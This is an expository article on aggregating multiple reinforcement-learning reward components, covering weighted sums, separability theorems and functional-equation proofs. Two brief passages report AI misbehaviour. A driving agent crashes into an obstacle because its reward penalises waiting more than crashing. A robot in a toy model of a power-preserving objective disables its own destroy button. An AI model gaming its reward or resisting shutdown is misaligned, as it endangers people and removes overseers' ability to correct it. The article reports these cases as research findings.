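# Combining several AI objectives or reward components into one value: when the combination must be a weighted sum

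## Objectives, rewards and ways of combining them

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy. A program scores what happens, and training adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This score is the reward. Designers nearly always want more than one thing from an agent, so they write several reward terms and need a rule for combining them into one number. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call this rule a scalarisation function or a utility function, and mathematicians call it an aggregation function. Here, "aggregate", written U, means any such rule, and its components are the quantities it combines. The usual choice is a weighted sum, which multiplies each component by a fixed weight and adds the results.

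### Several objectives, one number

In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) split a driving agent's task into safety, progress, comfort and conformance to traffic rules. These objectives conflict, since a car that never moves has no collisions but makes no progress. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), designers of such agents typically handle the conflict with a weighted linear combination.

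The weights then work as exchange rates, which can have bad consequences. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car whose path is blocked by a static obstacle. A human driver would wait. The agent may drive into the obstacle, because the penalty for making no progress grows with every moment of waiting, while the penalty for a crash is applied only once. With made-up figures, if the penalty is 0.01 for each step of waiting and 1 for a crash, then any wait of more than 100 steps scores worse than crashing. Changing the weights moves that threshold but doesn't remove it. Abouelazm and colleagues instead added a term for the risk that builds up before a collision, and they stopped penalising timeouts. Collisions fell by 21% on average compared with baseline rewards. Their reward is still a weighted sum while the car is driving, but a crash, leaving the road or reaching the goal replaces the whole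 sum with a separate score.

Language models have the same problem with different components. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) write in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that developers now routinely optimise rewards for correctness, output format and length together. In their experiments with three rewards, accuracy had a weight of 1.0, format 0.5 and length 0.3. Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) report in *OCRia-1 Technical Report* that OCRia-1, a model that transcribes document pages, learned from a reward with thirty-four terms. Twelve of the terms are penalties that stay at zero unless the output contains a particular error, such as a table split in two.

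Rewards are combined into one value so that training can strengthen some behaviours over others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, samples several responses to the same prompt and strengthens those whose reward is above the group's average. If one response is more accurate than the others but also longer, "above average" is undefined until someone decides how much extra length a gain in accuracy justifies. In general, no policy maximises every reward at once, and *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls a single weighted score the "dominant practical workaround".

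Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, object that a weighted sum loses information, because with equal weights a response that scores (1, 0) gets the same total as one that scores (0, 1). This is true, but the loss comes from reducing two scores to one number rather than from adding them. Any function that treats the two components alike, linear or not, gives those two responses the same score.

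Objectives do not always have to be combined into one number before training. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a public transport system that trades commuters' time against pollution, in a market where the price of pollution credits changes constantly. Planners can work out in advance a set of policies that contains a best one for every possible price, then choose from it once they know the price. In other cases, a committee debates which of the finished policies to use. Roijers and colleagues think someone still combines the objectives into one judgement before a policy goes into use, even if they never state that judgement.

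### States, returns and lotteries

The state is the situation the agent is in, such as the car's position and speed and the traffic around it. An action is what the agent does in that state, such as braking. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, and the return is the total reward over an episode.

Later rewards usually count for less in that total. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward at the last of 32 steps counts about 73% as much as the same reward at the first.

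A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state and action. A penalty for speeding now is Markov, but a penalty that applies only to the third speeding offence is not, unless the state includes a count of earlier offences. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected sum of a single reward can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a Markov reward can capture a goal in this way only if the preferences behind the goal satisfy five conditions.

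Several of those conditions concern lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities, such as "outcome A on heads, outcome B on tails". When chance affects what happens, a policy leads to a lottery over returns rather than a single return, so ranking policies means ranking lotteries.

### Five properties of an aggregate

In the table below, x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and y = (y₁, …, yₙ) are lists of components, except in the three aggregates on the right. Those have just two components, x and y, which are never negative.

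| Property | Condition | √x + √y | min(x, y) | ½x + ½y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | U(x) ≤ U(y) whenever xᵢ ≤ yᵢ for every i | yes | yes | yes |
| Additively separable | U(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) | yes | no | yes |
| Additive | U(x + y) = U(x) + U(y) | no | no | yes |
| Linear (a weighted sum) | U(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ | no | no | yes |
| Affine | U(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + c | no | no | yes |

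An aggregate is monotone if improving one component while the others stay fixed never lowers the total, and strictly monotone if it always raises the total. An affine aggregate is a weighted sum plus a constant c. The constant shifts every option's score equally, so it never changes which option scores highest, but it breaks additivity unless it is zero. With c = 3, an option that scores zero on every component gets a total of 3, and combining two such options also gives 3, although additivity would require 6.

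The word "additive" is confusing because the literature uses it for three different properties. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a utility function is additive if each attribute has its own subvalue and the subvalues add up. For someone looking for a flat, 40 square metres might be worth 1, a central location 2 and a rent of £500 a month −1, for a total of 2. This property, additive separability, does not require the subvalue of floor space to rise linearly with area. In algebra, a function is additive if it gives the same result whether you add the inputs before applying it or add the outputs afterwards. The aggregate √x + √y is additive in the textbook's sense but not in the algebraic sense, because it gives (10, 0) a score of 3.16, while two lots of (5, 0), scored separately, total 4.47. When Roijers and colleagues write of "additive returns", they mean that rewards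 add up over time. These different uses make it easy to show that an aggregate has one term per component, call it additive, and then wrongly treat it as linear. Using "additive" only for the algebraic property avoids this mistake.

Some aggregates in use are not even separable, meaning that they cannot be written as a sum with one term per component. The driving reward in *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies the car's progress at each step by six quality factors, including speed, comfort and time to collision, and then subtracts penalties for near-critical situations. Because the factors multiply, a smoother ride raises the reward more when the car is making more progress.

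### Three options and two aggregates

Roijers and colleagues give an example from mining. A company can send its equipment to a site with only the first mineral, to a site with only the second, or to a site that has both but less in total. Put numbers on it, in kilos of each mineral:

- A = (10, 0)
- B = (0, 10)
- C = (4, 4)

Suppose the owner prefers C, perhaps because it keeps clients with different interests happy. No weighted sum with nonnegative weights can express this preference. If the weights are w and 1 − w, A scores 10w and B scores 10(1 − w). These two scores add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, while C scores 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4 whatever the weights are.

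C is still a reasonable option. Neither A nor B beats it on both minerals, so it is on the Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on one component without losing on another. A weighted sum doesn't pick C because it lies below the straight line from A to B, whose midpoint is (5, 5). If C were (6, 6), equal weights would pick it.

If the options are scored with √x + √y, A and B each get √10 ≈ 3.16 and C gets 2 + 2 = 4, so C scores highest. This aggregate is strictly monotone and has one term per component. It differs from a weighted sum only in that the first few kilos of a mineral count for more than later ones.

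The right aggregate depends on what the owner wants. If the company sells both minerals at fixed prices and cares only about money, a weighted sum with the prices as weights is exactly right, and C is a bad choice at any prices. If the owner needs some of each mineral, a weighted sum misrepresents the goal whatever the weights.

An aggregate can be monotone and have one term per component without being a weighted sum, as with √x + √y. A further condition is needed to make it a weighted sum. The candidates all require the aggregate to respect some form of addition: sums of rewards, probability-weighted averages, or totals over time. Whether such a requirement is reasonable depends on what is being added and on the scale used to measure the components.

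### Where the aggregate goes

What gets added depends on the point at which the aggregate comes in. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, distinguish three places:

- Each step's rewards. The agent's score is the sum of the aggregated rewards. Mertens and colleagues' example is a car that hits things: the risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, and many gentle bumps do not add up to one violent crash.
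- The episode's return. Add up each component over the episode, apply the aggregate, and only then average over episodes. This is expected scalarised returns (ESR). It suits a patient who will go through a treatment once and cares about how that one course turns out.
- The average return. Average each component over many episodes first and apply the aggregate last. This is scalarised expected returns (SER), and it suits a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and watches its average power use, throughput and delay.

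With a weighted sum, the best policy is the same in all three places. *AETDICE* (2026), a paper on nonlinear aggregates, explains that a linear aggregate commutes with averaging, so the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward. With a nonlinear aggregate, the best policy can depend on the place. Suppose a mining episode lasts ten days, without discounting. Under policy A, the company digs up (1, 0) every day. Under policy C, it digs up (1, 1) on four days and nothing on the other six. A fourth policy tosses a coin before each episode to choose between A and B.

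| Where √x + √y applies | A | C | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each day's rewards | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| The episode's return | 3.16 | 4 | 3.16 |
| The average return | 3.16 | 4 | 4.47 |

A beats C when the square root is applied to each day's rewards, but C wins when it is applied to the episode's return. When the square root is applied to the average return, the coin toss wins because its average is (5, 5), although each episode yields either (10, 0) or (0, 10). A sum with equal weights gives 5, 4 and 5 in every row. Choosing a square root therefore also requires choosing which of these quantities to apply it to, whereas a weighted sum requires only the weights.

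### What the numbers measure

The claim that no weights can pick C assumed that the gaps between numbers are meaningful, which is true of kilos but not of many components. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, classifies scales by which relabellings leave their content unchanged. On an ordinal scale, only the order matters, so an air-quality index numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could equally be numbered 1, 7, 8, 15, 23. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, the unit and the zero point are conventions, but the relative sizes of gaps are meaningful. On a ratio scale, such as length, only the unit is a convention.

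Suppose the second component were a rater's grade, and only the order of the grades carried information. Then B's 10 could be replaced by a 5, since 5 is still above C's 4. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, A scores 3, B scores 3.5 and C scores 4, so C wins under a weighted sum even though only a label has changed. This cannot happen on an interval scale, because a change of unit only rescales a weight and a change of zero only adds a constant. For components that share an ordinal scale, *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (2009) rules out ordinary arithmetic, which leaves operations that use only order, such as the minimum or the median.

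Suppose the components are measured on ratio scales, each with its own freely chosen unit, and a change of units may change only the unit of the total. The aggregate must then be a product with one factor per component, a result that Marichal credits to Aczél and colleagues. A sum with fixed weights does not meet this condition, because switching a component from metres to kilometres without adjusting its weight can change the ranking.

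In practice, designers often put the objectives on a common scale. Abouelazm and colleagues, for example, scale every driving objective to run from zero to one, which makes the weights easier to interpret. But this doesn't settle how much each step along the scale is worth. A step from 0 to 0.1 on safety may matter far more than a step from 0.9 to 1, yet a weighted sum of the scaled numbers counts them equally.

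Lotteries are one way to determine the gaps between the numbers. On an expected-utility (von Neumann–Morgenstern) scale, people's choices between gambles determine the numbers, so an outcome worth 5 is exactly as good as an even chance of 10 or 0. On such a scale, B's 10 could not change to 5 while C's 4 stayed the same.

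## One term per objective: what additive separability requires and allows

An aggregate like √x + √y scores each component on its own curve and then adds the scores, so a designer can choose the curve for safety without thinking about comfort. This works only if the amount of comfort worth giving up for extra progress, to the designer, does not depend on how safe the drive is. Decision theorists call this condition preferential independence.

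### Preferential independence

A group of components is preferentially independent of the others if the ranking of options that differ only within that group stays the same whatever levels the other components have. Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* gives an example where this fails. A commuter with ten gallons of petrol would rather have a car than a bicycle, but with no petrol she would rather have the bicycle. Her ranking of vehicles depends on the petrol, so no sum of a car score, a bicycle score and a petrol score can describe what she wants.

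Additive separability requires independence for every group of components, not only for each component alone. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a tenant prefers 50 square metres in the centre to 40 at the beach when both cost £500, but has the opposite preference when both cost £400. The tenant can still always prefer a bigger flat, a lower rent and the beach, other things equal, even though the trade-off between size and location depends on the rent. A sum of separate scores can't reproduce this reversal, because equal rents add the same amount to both totals and so can't change which flat scores higher.

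The textbook calls the condition on one objective at a time weak separability and the condition on every group of objectives strong separability. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) describes independence of a single attribute as a natural assumption in many domains, and independence of larger groups as a stricter one.

Blackorby, Primont and Russell (2018) point out in *Separability* that independence of just one group is also much weaker than additive separability. If the trade-off between x and y does not depend on z, the aggregate has the form G(h(x, y), z), where h is a summary score for x and y that can be a product or a minimum.

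### The Debreu–Gorman theorem

The economist Gérard Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, proved that independence of every group is enough for a separable aggregate, and W. M. Gorman later weakened the conditions. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, gives a precise modern version. Suppose that each component varies continuously over some range and that at least three components matter, meaning that changing them sometimes changes the ranking. Then a ranking of lists (x₁, …, xₙ) can be written as f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), with continuous terms, if and only if:

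- it is complete, so that any two lists can be compared;
- it is transitive;
- it is continuous, so that a strict preference survives small enough changes to either list;
- every group of components is preferentially independent of the rest.

Continuity excludes some rankings that a safety engineer might want. If safety always comes first and comfort only breaks ties, the ranking isn't continuous, because even the tiniest gain in safety outweighs any loss of comfort.

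Gorman showed that if two overlapping groups of components are each independent of the rest, so are their union, their overlap and the parts outside the overlap. It is therefore enough to put the components in a row and check each neighbouring pair, rather than every group. For a reward with 34 terms, like OCRia-1's, that would mean 33 checks instead of about 17 billion.

Many reward terms are pass or fail, so they don't meet the requirement of continuous variation. Exact conditions exist for components with finitely many levels, but they form an infinite sequence, and Wakker notes that there is no straightforward way to test them.

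Debreu's version also assumes that every combination of levels is possible. *The Separability Theorems* (2017), a chapter of the book *Weighing Goods*, warns that this assumption may be objectionable in some contexts. For a language model, a ten-word answer that contains a complete proof of a hard theorem may not exist, so it makes little sense to ask how it ranks. Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, show that a restricted set of options can be enough. Roughly, the set must have no gaps, even when one component is held fixed or when only options of equal rank are included.

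### How ties determine the curves

The proof constructs the curves from ties alone. Suppose a mine owner ranks lists of amounts of three minerals, and an interviewer can ask only which lists are equally good. The interviewer gives (0, 0, 0) the value 0 and one kilo of the first mineral the value 1. If one kilo of either other mineral ties with that, it also gets the value 1. If the owner says that 4 kilos of the first mineral alone is as good as (1, 1, 0), then 4 kilos has the value 1 + 1 = 2. If 9 kilos alone is as good as (4, 1, 0), then 9 kilos has the value 2 + 1 = 3. The values 0, 1, 2 and 3 at 0, 1, 4 and 9 kilos lie on the curve √x. Repeating the procedure with smaller units gives points in between, and continuity completes the curve.

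The method works only if the values add up consistently. Suppose 4 kilos of the second mineral also has the value 2. Then (4, 1, 0) and (1, 4, 0) both total 3, so the owner had better be indifferent between them. Preferential independence guarantees it:

1. (4, 0, 0) ties with (1, 0, 1). Add a kilo of the second mineral to both, and (4, 1, 0) ties with (1, 1, 1).
2. (0, 4, 0) ties with (0, 1, 1). Add a kilo of the first mineral to both, and (1, 4, 0) ties with (1, 1, 1).

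Both lists tie with (1, 1, 1), so they tie with each other. This argument needs the third mineral because, with only two components, the only groups are the single components, and strong separability reduces to the weak kind, as the lecture slides *Separable Preferences* explain. The consistency then has to be assumed separately, usually as double cancellation: if (a, b) is at least as good as (c, d), and (c, e) is at least as good as (f, b), then (a, e) is at least as good as (f, d). When the aggregate is a sum, adding the first two inequalities and cancelling the common terms gives the third. Debreu used a weaker "hexagon condition", according to Wakker's *Additive Representation for Equally Spaced Structures* (1991).

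Bergstrom shows that an aggregate can rise strictly in both components and still fail this test. An example is x + y + xy² on nonnegative values. It gives (1, 1) and (3, 0) a score of 3, and it gives (3, 2) and (8, 1) a score of 17. Double cancellation then requires (1, 2) and (8, 0) to tie, but they score 7 and 8.

In the original proof, Debreu pictured the two-component case as a set of vertical lines, horizontal lines and curves that join equally good options. A separable aggregate exists when stretching the axes can turn those curves into parallel straight lines. For √x + √y, marking each axis in square roots does this.

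If the sum of one set of terms fᵢ gives the right ranking, the only other sets that do so have the form a·fᵢ + bᵢ, where the multiplier a is positive and the same for every component. Bergstrom gives a short proof for smooth terms. If two sums U = Σfᵢ and V rank everything alike, then V = F(U) for some increasing F. Differentiating both sides by xᵢ and then by a different component xⱼ gives 0 = F″(U)·fᵢ′·fⱼ′, because no term of V contains both components. The slopes fᵢ′ and fⱼ′ are positive, so F″ must be zero, and F is a straight line.

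So the curvature is part of the ranking itself, because no weighted sum of kilos ranks the minerals as √x + √y + √z does. But the theorem doesn't require square roots. Any continuous, increasing f₁, …, fₙ satisfy all its conditions, whether they flatten out, get steeper or do one and then the other. A weighted sum is the special case where all of them are straight lines, so separability and monotonicity alone don't require one.

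Every separable aggregate is a weighted sum if f₁(x₁) counts as the component instead of x₁, but the designer still has to judge which f₁ to use. A designer who adds up raw scores is assuming that they are already on the right scale.

Uniqueness, like existence, depends on the objectives varying continuously. Suppose accuracy and format are each scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Weights of 1 and 0.5 give the four possible results the same ranking as weights of 1 and 0.9, so the ranking leaves the relative weight largely undetermined.

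### Rankings that separate and aggregates that are sums

An aggregate that is not a sum can still rank options the same way as a sum. This happens when some increasing function turns the aggregate into a sum of separate terms, one per objective, because applying an increasing function leaves the ranking unchanged.

| Aggregate | Is it a sum of separate terms? | Can a sum give the same ranking? |
|---|---|---|
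| √x + √y | yes | yes, it already is one |
| xy, with x and y positive | no | yes: log x + log y |
| x + y + xy, with x and y nonnegative | no | yes: log(1 + x) + log(1 + y) |
| min(x, y) + z | no | no |
| xy + z | no | no |

The third aggregate, x + y + xy, is additively separable despite its xy term. It equals (1 + x)(1 + y) − 1, so adding 1 and taking the logarithm gives two separate terms. Bergstrom gives a calculus test for less obvious cases: the logarithm of the ratio of the two partial derivatives must split into a part with only x and a part with only y. This logarithm splits for x + y + xy, where the ratio is (1 + y)/(1 + x), but not for x + y + xy², where the ratio is (1 + y²)/(1 + 2xy).

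In the last two rows, the trade-off between x and z depends on y. Under min(x, y) + z, the options (2, y, 0) and (1, y, ½) score 1 and 1.5 when y is 1, but 2 and 1.5 when y is 2, so their order reverses. Under xy + z, the order of (2, y, 0) and (1, y, 1.5) also reverses, with scores of 2 and 2.5 when y is 1, and 4 and 3.5 when y is 2. A logarithm turns the product xy alone into a sum, but the logarithm of xy + z doesn't split into one term per objective.

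The aggregates xy and log x + log y give the same ranking of outcomes known for certain, but they can rank gambles differently. Suppose the choice is between a sure (5, 5) and a coin toss between (1, 1) and (9, 9). The average product is 25 for the sure option and 41 for the toss, so the product favours the toss. With natural logarithms, the averages are 3.22 and 2.20, so the sum of logs favours the sure option. Since training usually maximises an average, showing that a ranking is separable does not justify replacing one aggregate with another.

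*GTAlign* (2025), a method for training language-model assistants, combines a score for the user's welfare and a score for the model's welfare by taking the square root of their product. When both scores are positive, this ranks outcomes the same way as a sum of logarithms, but the equivalence fails when either score is zero. Two of *GTAlign*'s stated requirements are that the total must strictly rise if one side gains and the other does not lose, and that the total must be zero whenever either side has zero. These requirements contradict each other if the user has zero and the model's score rises from 1 to 2. The square root of the product satisfies the second requirement, so preferential independence fails at zero too, because a gain for the model raises the total only if the user's score is above zero.

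The square root of a product is one of the power means, a family that *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses for multi-objective reinforcement learning. A power mean raises each component to a power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. The pairs (9, 1) and (4, 4) score 5 and 4 at p = 1, tie at 4 when p = ½, and score 3 and 4 under the geometric mean. Every finite p gives a separable ranking on positive values, although the minimum does not. Requiring separability therefore doesn't determine which of the two pairs ranks higher.

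### An objective for preserving human power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, use Debreu's theorem to design an objective for an AI system. Their system doesn't try to learn what people want. It tries to keep people able to achieve whatever they might want. For each person and each possible goal, it calculates a capability C between 0 and 1, which is roughly the probability that the person attains the goal, discounted for delay. It then combines capabilities into each person's power I, and everyone's power into a total P:

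- I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summing over goals, with ζ (zeta) greater than 1
- P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summing over people, with ξ (xi) greater than 0

Power is measured in bits. Someone who can choose with certainty among k goals has log₂ k bits of power, so two goals give 1 bit and eight give 3.

The derivation of I begins with an independence axiom. If a goal is equally attainable in two situations, how attainable it is must not affect which situation gives the person more power. By Debreu's theorem, this axiom together with continuity and strict monotonicity gives a sum of terms f(C), where f can still be any increasing curve.

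The Delay Invariance axiom determines the shape of f. It requires the ranking of situations to stay the same if everything takes longer, so that every capability shrinks by the same factor γ. The sum of f(γC) then ranks situations as the sum of f(C) does. By uniqueness, f(γC) = a·f(C) + b, where a and b depend only on γ. Another axiom requires that adding an unreachable goal change nothing, so f(0) = 0 and therefore b = 0. The resulting equation is related to Cauchy's, and its only increasing solutions are power functions, with f(C) proportional to C^ζ.

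A plain sum of capabilities, ζ = 1, still satisfies all of this. Heitzig and Potham exclude it with a "reliability preference", the requirement that shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. With ζ = 2, the value they favour, a person who is certain of one goal and has no chance of another gets 1² + 0² = 1, while a person with a half chance of each gets ¼ + ¼ = ½. A plain sum would give both people 1. The outer logarithm comes from a further axiom, that a person's power in two unrelated situations should add up. The logarithm does not change how situations rank for that person.

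The same argument applies across people. Because power is a logarithm, a common delay subtracts the same number of bits from everyone. Delay Invariance therefore allows only linear and exponential functions, so a plain sum of everyone's bits is again a candidate. Heitzig and Potham reject it using either inequality aversion or an axiom that some losses to one person cannot be made up by any gain to another. However, another of their axioms already excludes it. That axiom requires that adding an all-powerful person leave the total unchanged, but under a plain sum that person's term would grow without limit.

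The result strongly protects people with little power. With ξ = 1, if two people have 1 bit each, P is 0. If one drops to 0 bits while the other rises to 10, P falls slightly below 0, although the sum of their bits rises from 2 to 10. With ξ = 3, if eight people have 1 bit each and one loses that bit, no gain to the other seven can make up for the loss. Heitzig and Potham accept that some of their axioms may look extreme, and defend them by appealing to minimal individual rights.

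Delay Invariance is a substantive assumption, and someone could reasonably reject it. Suppose a goal counts for little until a person has at least an even chance of attaining it. Then capabilities of 0.6 on two goals give more power than 0.9 on one goal and nothing on the other. Multiplying all the capabilities by 0.6 reverses the order, because the first person now has 0.36 on each goal and the second still has 0.54 on one. On this view the ranking is still separable, but f is a steep S-shaped curve rather than a power function.

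The full objective also aggregates over time and chance, using similar axioms. In a toy model with a pause button and a button that destroys the robot, the robot disables the destroy button for most parameter values, because losing the robot would permanently reduce people's power. It leaves the pause button working unless pausing is too likely or too harmful to the person it helps. All of this is theory so far, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent red-teaming of the approach.

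### When the worth of a part depends on the whole

The main objection to preferential independence is that it often fails. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) notes that interaction between criteria easily violates it in real situations. Mongin and Pivato recall two problems long known to economists. Separability makes it impossible to classify goods as complements or substitutes, and it conflicts with habit formation, where what someone consumes today changes the value of consuming it tomorrow. The human-power objective has a similar gap, because a sum with one term per person leaves out anything a group can do that no member can do alone. Heitzig and Potham mention counting the power of every group instead, which would give up the one-term-per-person form.

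When the value of one component depends on another, a common reply is that the components were badly chosen. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* discusses someone who likes a glass of wine now and then, but not every day, so the value of wine on Tuesday depends on whether they had it on Monday. Each day's entry could record both whether the person has wine and whether they had it the day before, so that a single entry captures the dependence. An engineer designing a driving system can do the same by scoring time to collision instead of scoring speed and gap separately. At 30 metres per second, the time to collision is 5 seconds with 150 metres of clear road, which is fine, and half a second with 15 metres, which is dangerous.

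Redrawing the list of objectives also fixes double counting. In the textbook's flat example, a small central flat scores −2 and a large suburban one scores 0 when the list contains location, size and rent. If "short commute" and "can get up later" are added as separate items, the central flat scores 0 and the suburban one −2, although the flats are the same. Heitzig and Potham see the same danger in their sum over goals, where a goal with many variants is counted many times. One remedy they suggest is to derive the goals from the model's possible states of the world instead of choosing them by hand.

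This reply is unsatisfying because it can always succeed. If min(x, y) counts as one component, min(x, y) + z becomes a plain sum. If the whole outcome counts as one component, independence holds trivially. Merging components also loses the practical advantage of separability. With ten yes-or-no attributes, separate terms need at most 20 numbers, while a score for every combination needs 1,024. Mongin and Pivato make the related complaint that grouping attributes can hide part of the aggregation in the definitions. New components may also fail to vary freely. What happened on Monday determines Tuesday's entry for "wine yesterday", so some of the combinations that Debreu's theorem requires are impossible.

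*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests a more principled defence, which is that failures of separability show that the list does not yet contain what the person basically wants. If someone wants happiness for its own sake, more happiness should always be an improvement when everything else they care about stays the same. This is plausible, but it supports only weak separability. The theorem also requires the trade-off between happiness and social standing to be the same in good health as in bad, and the argument gives no reason why it should be.

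Designers can also keep the sum without limiting each term to one objective. Generalised additive independence allows terms for overlapping groups of objectives, such as f(speed, gap) + g(gap, comfort). *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* reports that AI researchers often relax full independence in this way.

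## Why additivity over sums forces a weighted sum

Separability lets a designer apply any increasing function to each component. Additivity, the requirement that U(x + y) = U(x) + U(y), removes that freedom. For example, if a mine sends out two truckloads, their combined value must equal the sum of their separate values. Additivity and monotonicity together imply that U is a weighted sum.

### The proof

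The argument is the same for any number of components, so take two minerals.

1. The load (x, y) is the sum of (x, 0) and (0, y), so U(x, y) = U(x, 0) + U(0, y). Call the first term g(x) and the second h(y). U now has one term per component.
2. Since (s, 0) + (t, 0) = (s + t, 0), each term is additive by itself: g(s + t) = g(s) + g(t). This is Cauchy's equation, which Augustin-Louis Cauchy solved for continuous functions in 1821.
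3. Setting s = t = 0 gives g(0) = 2g(0), so g(0) = 0. Adding up ones gives g(2) = 2g(1), g(3) = 3g(1) and so on.
4. Three thirds make one, so 3g(⅓) = g(1) and g(⅓) = ⅓g(1). In the same way, g(q) = q·g(1) for every fraction q. If components can be negative, g(−q) = −g(q), because the two must add up to g(0) = 0.
5. An irrational number such as √2 lies between 1.414 and 1.415. Since g is monotone, g(√2) lies between 1.414·g(1) and 1.415·g(1). More decimal places narrow the gap to nothing, so g(√2) = √2·g(1).

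The same steps apply to h, so U(x, y) = w₁x + w₂y, where w₁ = g(1) and w₂ = h(1). Neither weight is negative, because g(1) and h(1) can't be lower than g(0) and h(0), which are zero. Each weight is the value of one unit of its component when the other component is zero.

The proof works for components that are never negative, such as amounts in kilos, but it assumes that the sum of two possible lists of component values is also possible. This fails if a component has a maximum.

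### What monotonicity does

Steps 1 to 4 don't use monotonicity, so additivity alone determines the score of every rational value. Without a further condition, an irrational value can get a very different score from the rational values near it. For example, let g(a + b√2) = a for all rational a and b. This g satisfies Cauchy's equation, but it gives 99 a score of 99 and 70√2 (about 98.995) a score of 0.

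In 1905 Georg Hamel showed how to extend such functions to all real numbers. The construction requires the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that allows infinitely many choices without a rule for making them. Nobody can write down the resulting function explicitly, and its graph comes arbitrarily close to every point in the plane. Weak conditions exclude these functions. An additive g is linear if it is continuous at one point, monotone on one interval, or even just bounded above on one interval.

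None of this should worry an engineer, because computers store components as rational numbers. In practice, monotonicity is useful only for excluding negative weights.

### Different baselines, same slope

Additivity also requires a zero load to have zero value. Pexider's equation, f(s) + g(t) = h(s + t), relaxes this requirement by allowing three different functions. For example, one inspector might score the morning's load with f, another the afternoon's with g, and head office the day's total with h.

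Setting t = 0 gives f(s) = h(s) − g(0), and setting s = 0 gives g(t) = h(t) − f(0). Put these back into the equation and

h(s + t) = h(s) + h(t) − f(0) − g(0).

So h(t) − f(0) − g(0) satisfies Cauchy's equation, and if it is monotone, it equals wt for some w. Then f, g and h are all affine with the same slope w, and the intercept of h is the sum of the intercepts of f and g. For example, if the morning inspector always adds 2 points and the afternoon inspector always adds 1, head office must add 3.

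This version also covers designers who care only about how options rank. Suppose a ranking is separable, with continuous terms f₁(x) + f₂(y), and adding the same amounts to every option never changes it. Adding c to every option's first component changes the terms to f₁(x + c) and f₂(y), which must still give the original ranking. By the uniqueness result for separable aggregates, the new terms are the old ones times a common multiplier, plus constants. The second term is unchanged, so the multiplier is 1, and f₁(x + c) = f₁(x) + b, where b depends only on c. This is Pexider's equation with f₁ in two of the three places, so f₁ is a straight line. By the same argument, so is f₂.

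The aggregate score can still be nonlinear. For example, (x + y)³ is not additive, but on nonnegative amounts it ranks options exactly as x + y does.

### Adding the same amounts to every option

The ranking doesn't have to be separable to begin with. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, prove that a complete and transitive ranking is a weighted sum with nonnegative weights, not all zero, if it meets three conditions:

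- it is continuous;
- an option that is better on every component ranks higher;
- adding the same list of amounts to two options never changes which ranks higher.

David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick had proved this in 1954 for components that can take any value.

The proof is geometric. Suppose options x and y are both at least as good as z, but their midpoint m is worse than z. Then x beats m. Adding (y − x)/2 to both x and m must preserve their ranking. This moves x to m and m to y, so m must beat y. But y is at least as good as z, which beats m, a contradiction. The set of options at least as good as z therefore contains all its midpoints, which with continuity means that it is convex. The same holds for the set of options worse than z. If the sets on both sides of a boundary are convex, the boundary is straight. With two components, the options that tie with z therefore form a straight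 line, and because shifting every option by the same amount must preserve the ranking, the lines through different options are parallel. Their common slope gives the ratio of the weights.

Continuity is necessary, because the safety-first ranking with comfort as a tie-breaker satisfies the other two conditions but isn't a weighted sum.

The condition must also cover additions that differ between components. The minimum satisfies a weaker condition, in which every component rises by the same amount. It ranks C = (4, 4) above A = (10, 0), and still does if both gain 3 kilos of each mineral. But if both gain 10 kilos of the second mineral only, they become (4, 14) and (10, 10), and A has the higher minimum. The aggregate √x + √y also reverses its ranking. It gives C 4 and A 3.16 before the addition, and C 5.74 and A 6.32 after it.

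This reversal may be reasonable. An owner who already has 10 kilos of the second mineral in the warehouse has good reason to send the equipment to the first site. Why, then, require a ranking to ignore such additions?

One reason is that a component's zero may be arbitrary. If each component's zero is arbitrary, moving the zeros should not change the ranking. Welfare economists apply this reasoning to people's utilities. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) considers a planner who can compare gains and losses between people but not their levels of utility. The planner's ranking must then stay the same when each person's utility is shifted by a different amount, or when the unit changes for everyone by the same factor. Together with Kenneth Arrow's conditions on social choice, this requirement makes the planner a utilitarian, who ranks options by the sum of utilities.

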